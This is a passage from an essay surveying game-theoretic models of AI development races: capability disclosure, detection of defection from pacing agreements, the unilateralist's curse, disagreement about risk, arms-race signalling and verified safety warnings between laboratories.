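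Once both teams learn that they are nearly level, a small cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory, so they have more reason to make one. They may instead learn that they are far apart, which gives the leader less reason to cut safety, but narrow leads are more common than wide ones. When µ is 1, teams that know nothing choose a safety level of 0.625. With full disclosure, a leader is at least that careful only if its lead is 0.5 or more, which happens in one race out of four. When µ is 2, learning of a wide lead cannot make teams any safer, because teams that know nothing already choose complete safety.

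Private knowledge causes harm in a different way. A team that knows it is weak also knows it is unlikely to win, and since its precautions matter only if it wins, it has little reason to take them. Stronger teams foresee this and take fewer precautions too. When µ is 1, even the strongest possible team is less careful than it would be if teams didn't know their own strength.

Private knowledge can be better or worse than full disclosure. A disaster under private knowledge usually requires a weak winner, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. With two teams, the chance that both are weak falls in inverse proportion to µ², while the chance of a narrow lead falls only in inverse proportion to µ. This is why disclosure looks slightly better in the first row and clearly worse in the last. Lower enmity also favours disclosure, and at full enmity disclosure is never safer than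 private knowledge.

Adding competitors matters more than any of this. If five teams race instead of two and µ is 2, the three figures become 50%, 60% and 60%. The race is then dangerous even when the teams have no information, and information makes it only somewhat worse.

Armstrong and colleagues call their result an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for harm from spreading true information. (Hazard information is different, and the model assumes everyone already has it.) They tentatively suggest that teams share more about their capabilities when enmity and µ are low and keep them private otherwise, though secrecy could also damage the trust that an agreement would need. The safest case is hardly a policy option, because it requires teams not to know their own abilities. In 2013 they thought AI research was close to that state, since organisations knew what resources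 they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

### When the best team only probably wins

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. When the teams are tied, either could win the whole prize by cutting safety slightly, so both abandon their precautions altogether. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call the rule that the higher score always wins a "strong assumption" because it leaves no room for luck in research. The fear of disclosure depends largely on this assumption.

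Their own model keeps the older model's scores, enmity and three information cases but makes the winner probabilistic. For two states with scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is 0, the winner is random. As *m* grows, a given difference in scores has more effect on who wins, and in the limit the higher score always wins, as in the older model. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time when *m* is 3 and 65% when *m* is 6.

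The next table shows how this affects the model's chance of disaster in the earlier example. It covers two states that know each other's capabilities, again with an enmity of 0.8.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Dead heat | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 15% | 10% |
| 6 | 58% | 55% | 32% |
| No limit (the higher score always wins) | 100% | 75% | 25% |

Luck makes a close race much less dangerous, because a small cut in safety no longer raises the chance of winning by much. It reduces the danger less when the leader is far ahead. At *m* = 6, the risk in such a race is even higher than in the older model, because the laggard, which takes fewer precautions, now sometimes wins.

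Revealing capabilities therefore has two opposing effects. States that learn they are close cut corners to win, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. A weak state that might have gambled on its rival also being weak, for example, can see that the gamble is hopeless. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, full disclosure is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Even then, the added risk can be small. In the older model, where the higher score is certain to win, the same values give an average risk of about 49% under both full disclosure and private knowledge.

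Part of the older result still holds: states that know nothing, even about themselves, are never worse off than states that each know only their own capability. The argument for openness is therefore that it is better than this private knowledge. That is the comparison that matters to real developers, since they do know something about themselves.

Nobody can measure decisiveness directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low early on, when researchers are still looking for an approach that works, and high when a new technology is another version of an existing one. On that view, a race between successive versions of similar AI models looks more decisive than one between untried approaches, and disclosure would be riskier late in the race than early. Beliefs also matter, because racers who wrongly think that progress has become quick and certain will cut corners to gain an advantage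 that doesn't exist.

Information about hazards also matters in the model, because in all three information cases the race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the average harm from a disaster rises. This differs from Tan's result because states in this model, unlike those in Tan's, can increase safety by accepting a lower chance of winning.

However, states have less reason to take precautions when the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. If the loser's safety level counts as much as the winner's, a state's own precautions remove only half as much risk. With an enmity of 0.9 and no knowledge of capabilities, the safety level that both states choose can then fall to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's tests could cause a disaster. As in the models without secrecy, the states' choices depend on the marginal risk.

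In all of these models, states receive their information from outside and neither choose what to reveal nor bluff. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this as a gap, since a state far ahead might show its strength to discourage rivals, while others might hide their progress or spy.

### Secrecy about whether a rival has slowed down

A model in which everybody moves once leaves out the other use of capability information, which is detecting defection. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on arms competition, makes this objection to static race models, including that of Armstrong and colleagues. Such models cannot show whether the threat of mutual defection would keep the parties cooperating. That threat works only if each side can find out that the other has defected.

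In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add this kind of secrecy to their model with a moving safety threshold. A firm keeps each new capability internal for a fixed lag *L* before deploying it, and its rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. Profits and danger also depend only on deployed capability. Both firms start out pacing, and each keeps to the agreed speed *g* as long as everything it observes is consistent with the other doing the same. If a firm sees its rival's capability run ahead, it races from then on.

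A firm that cheats can therefore race unseen for *L* units of time. By the time its rival responds, it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, which it keeps until a disaster occurs. Firms keep pacing only if cheating is worth less to them than continuing to pace.

The earlier numerical example had α = 2, β = 1, a discount rate of 3 and *g* = 0.5. Pacing was then worth 0.4 per unit of initial profit at any hazard. If the hazard beyond the threshold is a constant λ, the paper's formula for the value of cheating simplifies to

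*B*(*L*) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − exp(−(1.5 + λ)*L*) × [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)].

Pacing survives up to a lag of *L*\*, at which cheating is worth exactly 0.4. At a hazard of 0.7, the equation is 0.4545 − 0.0842 exp(−2.2*L*\*) = 0.4, so exp(−2.2*L*\*) is 0.648 and *L*\* is about 0.20. The same steps give the other rows.

| Hazard | Value of cheating if the rival sees it at once | Longest lag at which pacing survives | Secret lead at that lag |
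|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 or more | 0.333 or less | any lag | no limit |

The units of time are arbitrary, but profit growth gives a sense of their scale. In a lag of 0.20 units, a racing firm's own progress would multiply its profit by about 1.5, and in 0.61 units by about 3.4.

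Pacing can survive more secrecy when firms perceive greater danger. If a warning raised both firms' estimate of the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9, pacing could survive a detection lag three times as long. A firm that cheats has to survive the danger it creates to enjoy its lead, so the lead is worth less when the danger is greater. At a hazard of 1.0, a firm that cheated without ever being detected would get 1/2.5, or 0.4, which is no more than it gets by pacing, so detection no longer matters. Below the lower cutoff of 0.5, no amount of openness can sustain pacing.

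The two kinds of information can therefore partly substitute for each other. Firms that take the danger very seriously need less inspection, and firms that see a moderate danger can still hold back if they can watch each other closely. Neither guarantees restraint, because mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every lag in this version of the model.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside the company, such as METR, could do this. This is nearly the opposite of the older advice to keep capability information secret. The conclusions differ because the models allow different responses to the information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by taking fewer safety precautions. In the later model, a firm can also respond to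 a rival's cheating, and the prospect of that response may deter the rival from cheating.

Inspections might deter cheating without encouraging much corner-cutting. Companies are less likely to cheat on an agreed pace if rivals can tell when they speed up, but more likely to cut corners if they know a rival is almost level with them. Inspectors who confirmed only that a company was keeping to the agreed pace would reveal more about its speed than its position. None of these models tests such an arrangement, and a company would still learn something about its rival's position from the size of the projects under inspection.

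The assumption that internal models are harmless until deployment is a weak point, because a powerful AI system might escape control before its release. If internal models were dangerous too, a party that cheated would face the danger sooner, which should make cheating less attractive, but its rival would also face the danger without knowing it.

### When news of a stop travels slowly

Secrecy can also hide the fact that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops cannot restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the race ends in every equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped.

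During that delay, the unsuspecting rival keeps advancing, which takes business from the firm that has stopped and prolongs the danger. If the average delay is too long, stopping first is worse than racing forever, and a race to certain disaster becomes an equilibrium. Stopping together is still an equilibrium, but neither firm will stop first.

In the simplest version, the hazard λ is constant and high enough that both firms would like to stop together. The longest tolerable average delay is then (λ − α + β)/(*r*α), where *r* is the discount rate. For α = 0.5, β = 0.25, *r* = 0.1 and λ = 1, it is 15 units of time. Doubling the hazard raises it to 35. So in this model too, the firms can tolerate more secrecy when both see a greater danger.

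Quicker news does not remove every delay, because each firm would still rather stop second and keep whatever advantage it gains before it learns that its rival has stopped. This creates a war of attrition, in which both firms continue past the point where they would have stopped under perfect visibility. The overshoot is short when news is fast, because the advantage from holding out is then tiny compared with the risk of both continuing.

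A warning would have a different effect if the technology, once built, carried a permanent risk of collapse even after everyone had stopped. Stopping would then prevent only further increases in the risk. Fudenberg and Koh show that, in this case, a firm should compare the growth in profit from its own progress with the ratio of the hazard's rate of increase to the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard. With a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rising by 0.05 per unit of time, that ratio is 0.25 when the hazard is 0.1 and only 0.10 when it is 0.4. A firm whose profit grows at a rate of 0.2 would be ready to stop in the first case but would carry on in the second, because it has less expected future profit to protect. A warning that the existing danger is severe could therefore prolong the race. To shorten it, the warning would have to show that further progress makes the danger grow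 quickly.

Visibility can also backfire when each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. Two firms that would both like to stop could agree to do so on the same day, but each is tempted to race on a little longer and wait for proof that the other has stopped. The faster news arrives, the less a firm loses by waiting. News can therefore be fast enough to break the agreement but still too slow to make stopping first worthwhile.

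In the paper's example, which uses the same parameters and a hazard of 1, a firm sees about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news takes more than 2.3 units of time on average to arrive, stopping together is an equilibrium. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium is a race to disaster. If it takes less than 0.56 units, restraint becomes possible again, with one firm stopping first and the other following.

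With these parameters, this reversal occurs only when a firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop between about 7% and 12%. Even such low odds justify restraint because a lasting joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. At higher levels of trust, faster news only helps. If a firm puts the chance below about 5%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, even when each side would immediately see the other stop.

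## Models in which rivals disagree about the risk

Developers may disagree about how great the danger is. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, according to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Rivals can't tell from these remarks how much danger would make any of these men hold back. A race can then continue because the least worried developer keeps the others racing, or because worried developers underestimate how many of their rivals are worried too.

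### The least worried developer sets the pace

Suppose five developers could each take some risky step, such as letting a model direct its own training, and the step is too dangerous. All five want what is best for everyone. Each judges the step on its own evidence and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

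Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If *N* parties each independently misjudge a harmful step as worth taking with probability *f*, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average, but the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everyone.

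In a race, one developer's mistake can also change what the others want to do. In the worked example at *p* = 0.5, a developer whose rival races gets 1 by holding back and 2.5 by racing too. The four developers that judged the step correctly may therefore follow the one that misjudged it.

Sharing information or deferring to the group would help a great deal. The table applies several decision rules to the five developers. The last row assumes their errors follow a bell curve.

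| Who decides | Chance that the group takes the unsafe step |
|---|---|
| Each developer for itself | 41% |
| One developer, chosen in advance | 10% |
| A majority vote | 0.9% |
| All five, acting on the average of their estimates | 0.2% |

These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent. If all five developers relied on the same faulty safety test, they would be wrong together, and the chance would be 10% under every rule.

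Developers that can't communicate could still demand stronger evidence before acting. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, a lone decision-maker should act whenever it estimates a step's value to be above zero. Two decision-makers should each wait for an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four should each wait for a full standard deviation. The online essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse mainly afflicts people who forget that they might be wrong. But a company that demands stronger evidence may lose ground to rivals that don't, so this remedy is better suited to people who care about the common good than to competitors.

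Deciding by vote requires deciding who can vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people can't take a step only because they once judged it a bad idea and so never acquired the means. A vote among the companies now building advanced AI would leave out everyone who never started because they thought it too dangerous.

The same arithmetic can work against restraint. If a pause needs the consent of all five developers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it unnecessary, there is a 41% chance that at least one refuses.

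Another essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without the group's consent. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have stopped. They reply that people in the past may have been too deferential, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They add that the curse is worse when a step is irreversible, as losing control of a powerful AI might be.

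### When each side thinks it is the safer one

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a step is equally good or bad whoever takes it, but AI developers often disagree about this. Tan extends the model of a race already under way by letting each side believe its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's.

In the earlier example, going first was worth 40 more than going second, however bad a catastrophe would be, because both systems had the same 50% chance of being safe. Suppose each side now gives its own system a 50% chance and its rival's 40%. The advantage of going first rises to 50 if each side loses 100 in a catastrophe, and to 140 if each loses 1,000. Even with the smaller loss, a side would deploy for any prize above zero, just to stop its rival from deploying first.

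Tan calls this additional incentive the saviour premium and reads public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of the reasoning behind it. Developers that trust themselves more than they trust each other race faster when warned how terrible a catastrophe would be. They can't both be right that their own system is safer, and evidence that neither system is safer would remove the premium.

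Like Tan's main result, this assumes that the rival is going to deploy.

### What each side thinks the other believes

Worried developers may also race because they misjudge one another. Suppose that in the two-by-two example, worried developers put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5 and unworried ones put it at 0.2. Unworried developers always race. A worried developer holds back only if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will too.

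Suppose that 70% of developers are worried, but everyone thinks the figure is 50%. Even if every worried developer held back, each would expect its rival to hold back only half the time. Holding back would then be worth 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 and racing would be worth 2.5 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 3.75, so everyone races.

Suppose someone now publishes the true figure. For a worried developer that expects other worried developers to hold back, restraint is worth 4.5 and racing 4.25, so restraint among the worried is now an equilibrium, even though nobody has changed their mind about the danger.

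In that equilibrium, two randomly matched developers both hold back 49% of the time. In 42% of cases a worried developer holds back and an unworried one races, and in the other 9% both race. Worried developers are sometimes left behind, but their expected payoff is 4.5 instead of 2.5. Unworried developers' expected payoff also rises, from 4 to 6.8 by their own estimate of the danger.

Publication doesn't guarantee restraint. If worried developers expect one another to keep racing, the 70% figure gives them no reason to stop, so mutual racing is still an equilibrium.

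How developers learn the figure also matters. Suppose a researcher tells each of them privately. Developer A now knows that 70% are worried but thinks that B still believes 50%. A therefore expects B to race even if B is worried, and races too. Telling A that B has heard the figure removes this doubt, but B may still think that A hasn't heard it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein described a similar problem in his 1989 electronic mail game. Two players confirm a message back and forth over a line that occasionally fails, and no finite number of confirmations is enough for them to rely on each other. A public announcement avoids the problem if each developer sees the other hear it.

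The more developers are worried, the less sure a worried developer needs to be that a worried rival would hold back in order to hold back itself. It needs about a 60% chance that its rival will hold back. When 70% of developers are worried, it must therefore be more than 86% sure that a worried rival would do so (0.7 × 0.86 ≈ 0.6). When 90% are worried, 67% is enough.

An accurate survey can also do harm. If only 55% of developers were worried but everyone believed the figure was 70%, the worried ones might be holding back, and publishing the true figure would then start a race. Unworried developers also have a motive to claim in such a survey that they are worried, since a racing developer that puts the danger at 0.2 gets a payoff of 8 against a rival that holds back and 4 against one that races.

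### How a few committed racers can make everyone race

In the example with two kinds of developer, 30% were certain to race. A far smaller share can lead the others to race if those others differ in how reluctant they are. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, model two countries that each decide whether to acquire new weapons. Each country knows its own cost of arming but not its rival's. The cost can include political or moral objections as well as money.

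Suppose, for example, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Arming alone brings a gain of 0.5, and being the only unarmed country brings a loss of 12. A country with cost *c* then has these payoffs.

| | Rival arms | Rival does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | −*c* | 0.5 − *c* |
| Do not arm | −12 | 0 |

The 5% of countries with costs below 0.5 always arm. The other 95% would prefer that nobody armed. But if a country thinks its rival will arm with probability *r*, it does better to arm whenever its cost is below 0.5(1 − *r*) + 12*r*.

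Since at least 5% will arm, *r* is at least 0.05, and every country with a cost below 1.075 arms too. That is about 11% of countries. Once the others take this into account, the share rises to 17%, then to 25%, 34%, 44%, 55%, 69%, 84% and finally 100%. No time passes during these steps, because each country can work through them before it decides. In the only equilibrium, an arms race is certain, even though there is a 90% chance that neither country wanted one. If the committed share is reduced to 1%, the reasoning takes more steps, but every country still arms.

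Fear spreads to everyone when *F*(*c*) × *d* is at least *c* for every possible cost *c*, where *F*(*c*) is the share of countries with costs up to *c* and *d* is the loss from being the only one unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström call this the multiplier condition. It fails when few countries are close to being committed. Suppose costs cluster towards the top of the range, with *F*(*c*) = (*c*/10)², and the gain from arming alone is about 2.2, so that 5% of countries are again committed. Then, in one equilibrium, only 11% of countries arm. Whether fear spreads therefore depends as much on the moderately reluctant countries as on the committed ones.

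The fear also depends on doubt about both sides. If everyone knew one country's cost, and it was above 1.075, there would be an equilibrium in which that country and any rival that was not committed held back. In this example, 89% of countries have costs that high. One side could therefore remove much of the danger if it could credibly reveal its own motives.

### When talk can prevent the race

Countries could tell each other that they don't intend to arm. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because a country gives up nothing by making them and nobody enforces them. They seem useless here, since even a country that plans to arm wants its rival to stay unarmed and would therefore say the same thing.

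Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk makes an arms race less likely. Each country announces that it is a "Dove" or a "Hawk" before choosing whether to arm. The "normal" types, which have high costs of arming, say Dove. The "very tough" types, which have the lowest costs, also say Dove, though they intend to arm. Only the "fairly tough" types in between say Hawk.

If both sides say Hawk, both hold back, since each has revealed that it isn't committed to arming. If one says Hawk and the other says Dove, both arm. If both say Dove, the normal types hold back and the very tough types arm. The fairly tough types say Hawk, even though it leads to more arms races, because they care most about matching their rival's choice and saying Hawk always lets them know what that choice will be.

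Talk works because it takes the fairly tough types out of the group that says "Dove". Without talk, fear of the very tough types spreads through the fairly tough types to the normal ones. A normal type that hears "Dove" knows that its rival is either normal or very tough, and if very tough types are rare enough, it risks not arming. Solving the paper's equations for the numerical example shows that, without talk, both countries arm in every case.

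| Committed share | Both hold back | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| 1% | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 12% | 3% |

Talk makes every type better off on average, but very tough countries still deceive some normal ones. Baliga and Sjöström show that this deception is unavoidable, because a committed country would never reveal itself. Less helpful equilibria also exist, including one in which everyone ignores the messages.

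### How well the model fits AI

The result holds only if a country gains little by arming when its rival does not. If the gain is large enough to tempt most countries, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and Baliga and Sjöström say talk is then useless. People who expect superintelligence to bring lasting dominance believe the gain is enormous. Information about the hazard could still make talks useful. In the worked example, a developer that puts the danger at 0.2 will race whatever its rival promises, but one that puts it above 0.4 will hold back if it believes the promise. Developers may therefore need to be warned of the danger before talks can achieve anything.

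Baliga and Sjöström also assume that every country prefers to arm if its rival does. But in the AI race models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, a state or a leading firm that sees enough danger can prefer to slow down even if its rival races. Such states and firms can stop fear from spreading. In the arms example, if the loss from being left behind is 8 instead of 12, countries with costs above 8 never arm, and the chain stops once 20% of countries are arming.

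A developer's perceived risk can stand in for the cost of arming, since a developer that sees more danger is more reluctant to race. The model assumes that a country's cost is the same whatever its rival does, which Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge as a limitation, but the effect of shared risk depends on whether the rival races. When *p* rises from 0.2 to 0.5 in the worked example, the net gain from racing falls by 3 against a rival that holds back but only by 0.9 against one that races, because the rival's racing already creates most of the danger.

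The model also treats countries' costs as independent, so a country learns nothing about its rival from its own reluctance. AI developers face the same technology, and one frightened by its own test results may guess that its rivals have seen similar ones. That would make restraint easier to expect, but it may not be enough to change the model's result. Baliga and Sjöström cite work by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin suggesting that the result holds even when costs share a common influence, as long as countries still differ enough.

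Finally, the model has only two players, who each decide once. If a developer faces four rivals, each with a 5% chance of being committed, there is a 19% chance that at least one of them is. But real developers can watch each other and respond, which gives them alternatives to arming immediately out of fear.

### Should shared evidence end the disagreement?

If developers disagree because they have seen different evidence, they could pool it. A theorem in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) suggests that they might not even need to. In the theorem, two people start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Each then sees different evidence and forms a new estimate, called a posterior. Aumann proves that if the posteriors are common knowledge, they must be equal.

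An opinion carries information about the evidence behind it. Suppose two people think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely, and each tosses it once in private. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Two laboratories can know each other's estimates of a risk and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, and an AI system has a dangerous flaw in cases 1 and 4. Laboratory A can tell whether the true case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Laboratory B can tell only whether it is case 4. If the true case is 1, A puts the chance of a flaw at 1/2 and B puts it at 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate.

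The two can disagree because B doesn't know whether A knows B's estimate. If B says "1/3" aloud, both know that case 4 is out. If A still answers "1/2", B can infer that A is not looking at cases 3 and 4, because A would otherwise have dropped to zero. B then moves to 1/2 as well, so the disagreement ends even though they only said aloud what each already knew.

A single exchange of estimates may not be enough to produce agreement, because the same estimate can rest on different amounts of evidence. In the coin example, a person who saw three heads in four tosses would give the same estimate, 2/3, as someone who saw one head in one toss. Aumann shows that people who kept exchanging estimates would eventually agree. Two laboratories could agree sooner by publishing their tests along with their estimates.

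All this assumes that rivals start with the same prior, and they may not. Suppose one laboratory initially puts the chance that an approach is catastrophic at 10%, and another puts it at 50%. Both then see a test result that is three times as likely if the approach is catastrophic as if it is not. The first moves to 25% and the second to 75%, so the same evidence has widened the gap between them. With the payoffs in the worked example, the first would still race, because 25% is below the 0.4 threshold. A second result of equal strength would move them to 50% and 90%. They would still disagree, but both would now be above the threshold and willing to hold back if the other did.

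Scholars have long disagreed about whether rational people can have different priors. Aumann discusses the economist John Harsanyi's view that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Yet Aumann admits that people who respect each other's opinions often "disagree heartily", perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic errors. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may also disregard information they find unpleasant. Developers whose income depends on continuing their work have an obvious reason to disregard evidence of risk. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that Aumann's theorem is much help in understanding practical disputes, which often continue after everyone has seen the facts.

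The theorem also requires trust. Aumann says that if two people trust each other, telling each other their posteriors makes those posteriors common knowledge. Competitors have reason not to trust each other, because a developer that plans to race gains by exaggerating the danger to frighten its rival into holding back. A race can also reduce the evidence available to share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public, and would make the United States and China less likely to cooperate on safety research.

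## Models of one developer warning another

Developers are often the first to see evidence of danger, because they test their most capable models before anybody else can use them. A developer that finds something alarming has to decide whether to tell others. If it does, its rivals have to decide whether to believe the warning.

Firms usually keep quiet about what goes wrong in their research. Akcigit and Liu (2016), in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition*, model firms that hide their dead ends because each benefits when its competitors waste time on them. When developers share a risk, each has more reason to warn its rivals, since a rival's accident could ruin it too. But each also benefits when a rival slows down unnecessarily, so rivals have reason to doubt its warnings.

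### Why a rival might not believe a warning

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight when some settlement would leave both sides better off. Private information about strength or resolve can prevent such a settlement because states can often do better by misleading each other than by sharing what they know. In Fearon's model, one state decides how much to take without knowing whether the other would fight over it. If the other can first make an announcement with no penalty for lying, it will say whatever leads the first state to take the least, whether or not it would fight, so the first state learns nothing from the announcement.

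This can make true warnings fail as well as false ones. On 18 July 1914, the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders took little notice, because they knew Russia had reason to say this whether or not it was true.

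An AI developer may ignore a rival's warning even when it is true, because a rival that planned to race and had found no danger in its tests would also want to frighten the developer into holding back.

Developers can also understate danger. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, notes that the tobacco and oil industries exaggerated scientific uncertainty to avoid regulation. AI companies could mislead people without saying anything false, for instance by publishing a good score on one measure and omitting a poor score on a related one.

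### Signals that are costly to fake

Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if a less determined state might not want to send it. Even an expensive signal is uninformative if a bluffing state would send it too. Rosenstock makes a similar point with animals. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle can't leap that high. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have bright colours too. Published AI ethics principles are more like the frogs' colours, because any company can adopt them.

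In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2021) sorts costly signals into four kinds by when the sender incurs the cost. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, has applied the four kinds to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Building test facilities |
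| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to account for the use of AI chips |
| Reducible | At once, but it can recover some of the cost | Investing in more interpretable models |

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They find that sunk and installment costs work badly as signals. An aggressive state gains even more from being trusted than a restrained one does, so it will incur the same costs and wait for its chance.

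The worked example has this problem too. Suppose a signal of worry would persuade the rival to hold back. A developer that puts the danger at 0.5 would then get 6 from mutual restraint instead of 2.5 from mutual racing, a gain of 3.5. One that puts it at 0.2 and plans to race anyway would get 8 instead of 4, a gain of 4. So the unworried developer would pay any signalling fee that the worried one would.

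Tying hands can work better. If a developer lost more than 2 by racing after promising restraint, it would get less than 6 from racing against a rival that held back. Even an unworried developer would then keep its promise as long as its rival did. Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone could impose a large enough penalty on a state about to gain overwhelming power. They see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that a state places in escrow and forfeits if it breaks its commitment, though governments have little experience using them this way.

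A developer can also try to persuade its rival by slowing down first. In the worked example, holding back while the rival races lowers a worried developer's payoff by 1.5 and an unworried one's by 2.4, so a long enough pause would be worthwhile only for the worried one. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic held back an early version of Claude in 2022 to avoid setting off a race, and NDTV reports that the company lost its market lead as a result. A pause can persuade a rival only if the rival knows about it and knows the company had something worth releasing.

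A developer can offer evidence that others can check, instead of accepting a loss to be believed. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that people can better judge how far to trust a developer when they can scrutinise its claims. Such evidence is easier to provide for a warning than for a promise of restraint, because a single demonstration can show that a model can do something dangerous. Patell and Guest point out that to confirm a country has no threatening AI, its adversaries would also have to rule out secret data centres.

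But proving a claim can reveal more than the sender wants. Fearon writes that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan might have won concessions by correcting the Russians, but to convince them it would have had to explain how it planned to win, which would have made winning harder. An AI developer that proves its model is dangerous may likewise reveal how advanced the model is.

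### What a rival learns from a verified warning

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a warning that everyone can verify. A laboratory tests its AI and, if it finds evidence of a dangerous capability, can publish the evidence or stay silent. If it publishes, outside defenders respond, for example by patching vulnerable software, which makes an accident less likely. A rival laboratory also sees the warning and either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up. An accident would hurt both laboratories.

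The warning proves only that the danger exists and includes no technical instructions or performance scores. But dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival also learns something about the sender's progress. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of evaluations find evidence of danger. The laboratory is advanced in 70% of those cases and in 10% of the rest. An advanced laboratory has a valuable lead that its rival could still overcome. (If the lead were insurmountable, news of it would discourage the rival.)

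The rival gains 10 from speeding up if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. The rival also loses 3 by speeding up, or 6 if the danger is real, because rushing then adds more to the risk of an accident. If the laboratory published every dangerous finding, the rival would face these prospects.

| | Chance that the laboratory is advanced | Expected gain from speeding up | Expected cost | Net |
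|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evaluation | 22% | 2.2 | 3.6 | −1.4 |
| After a warning | 70% | 7 | 6 | +1 |

The warning raises the expected loss from speeding up by 2.4 and the expected gain by 4.8, so the rival still has reason to speed up even though it fully believes the danger is real.

More generally, suppose speeding up is worth *V* to the rival against an advanced laboratory and *v* against a less advanced one. Let *c* be its ordinary cost and *h* the extra cost when the danger is real. After a warning, the rival gains by speeding up only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced exceeds (*c* + *h* − *v*)/(*V* − *v*), which is 60% here. Ding shows that voluntary warnings trigger some acceleration whenever the share of advanced laboratories among those with dangerous findings is above this threshold. If that share were 50% instead of 70%, the rival would keep to its plan after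 every warning.

### Why advanced laboratories stay silent more often

In Ding's model, a laboratory publishes only if it expects to benefit. Suppose that publishing gains it 4 from a lower accident risk and any outside reward. Publishing also takes work, such as validating the finding and removing details that attackers could use, which reduces the laboratory's payoff by an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3 and one that isn't advanced loses 1, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect.

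Suppose the rival sped up after every warning. Advanced laboratories would publish only when the cost was below 1, and the others when it was below 3. Advanced laboratories would then issue 44% of warnings, so the rival would do better to keep its planned pace. If the rival never sped up, both kinds of laboratory would publish when the cost was below 4. Advanced laboratories would then issue 70% of warnings, so the rival would want to speed up.

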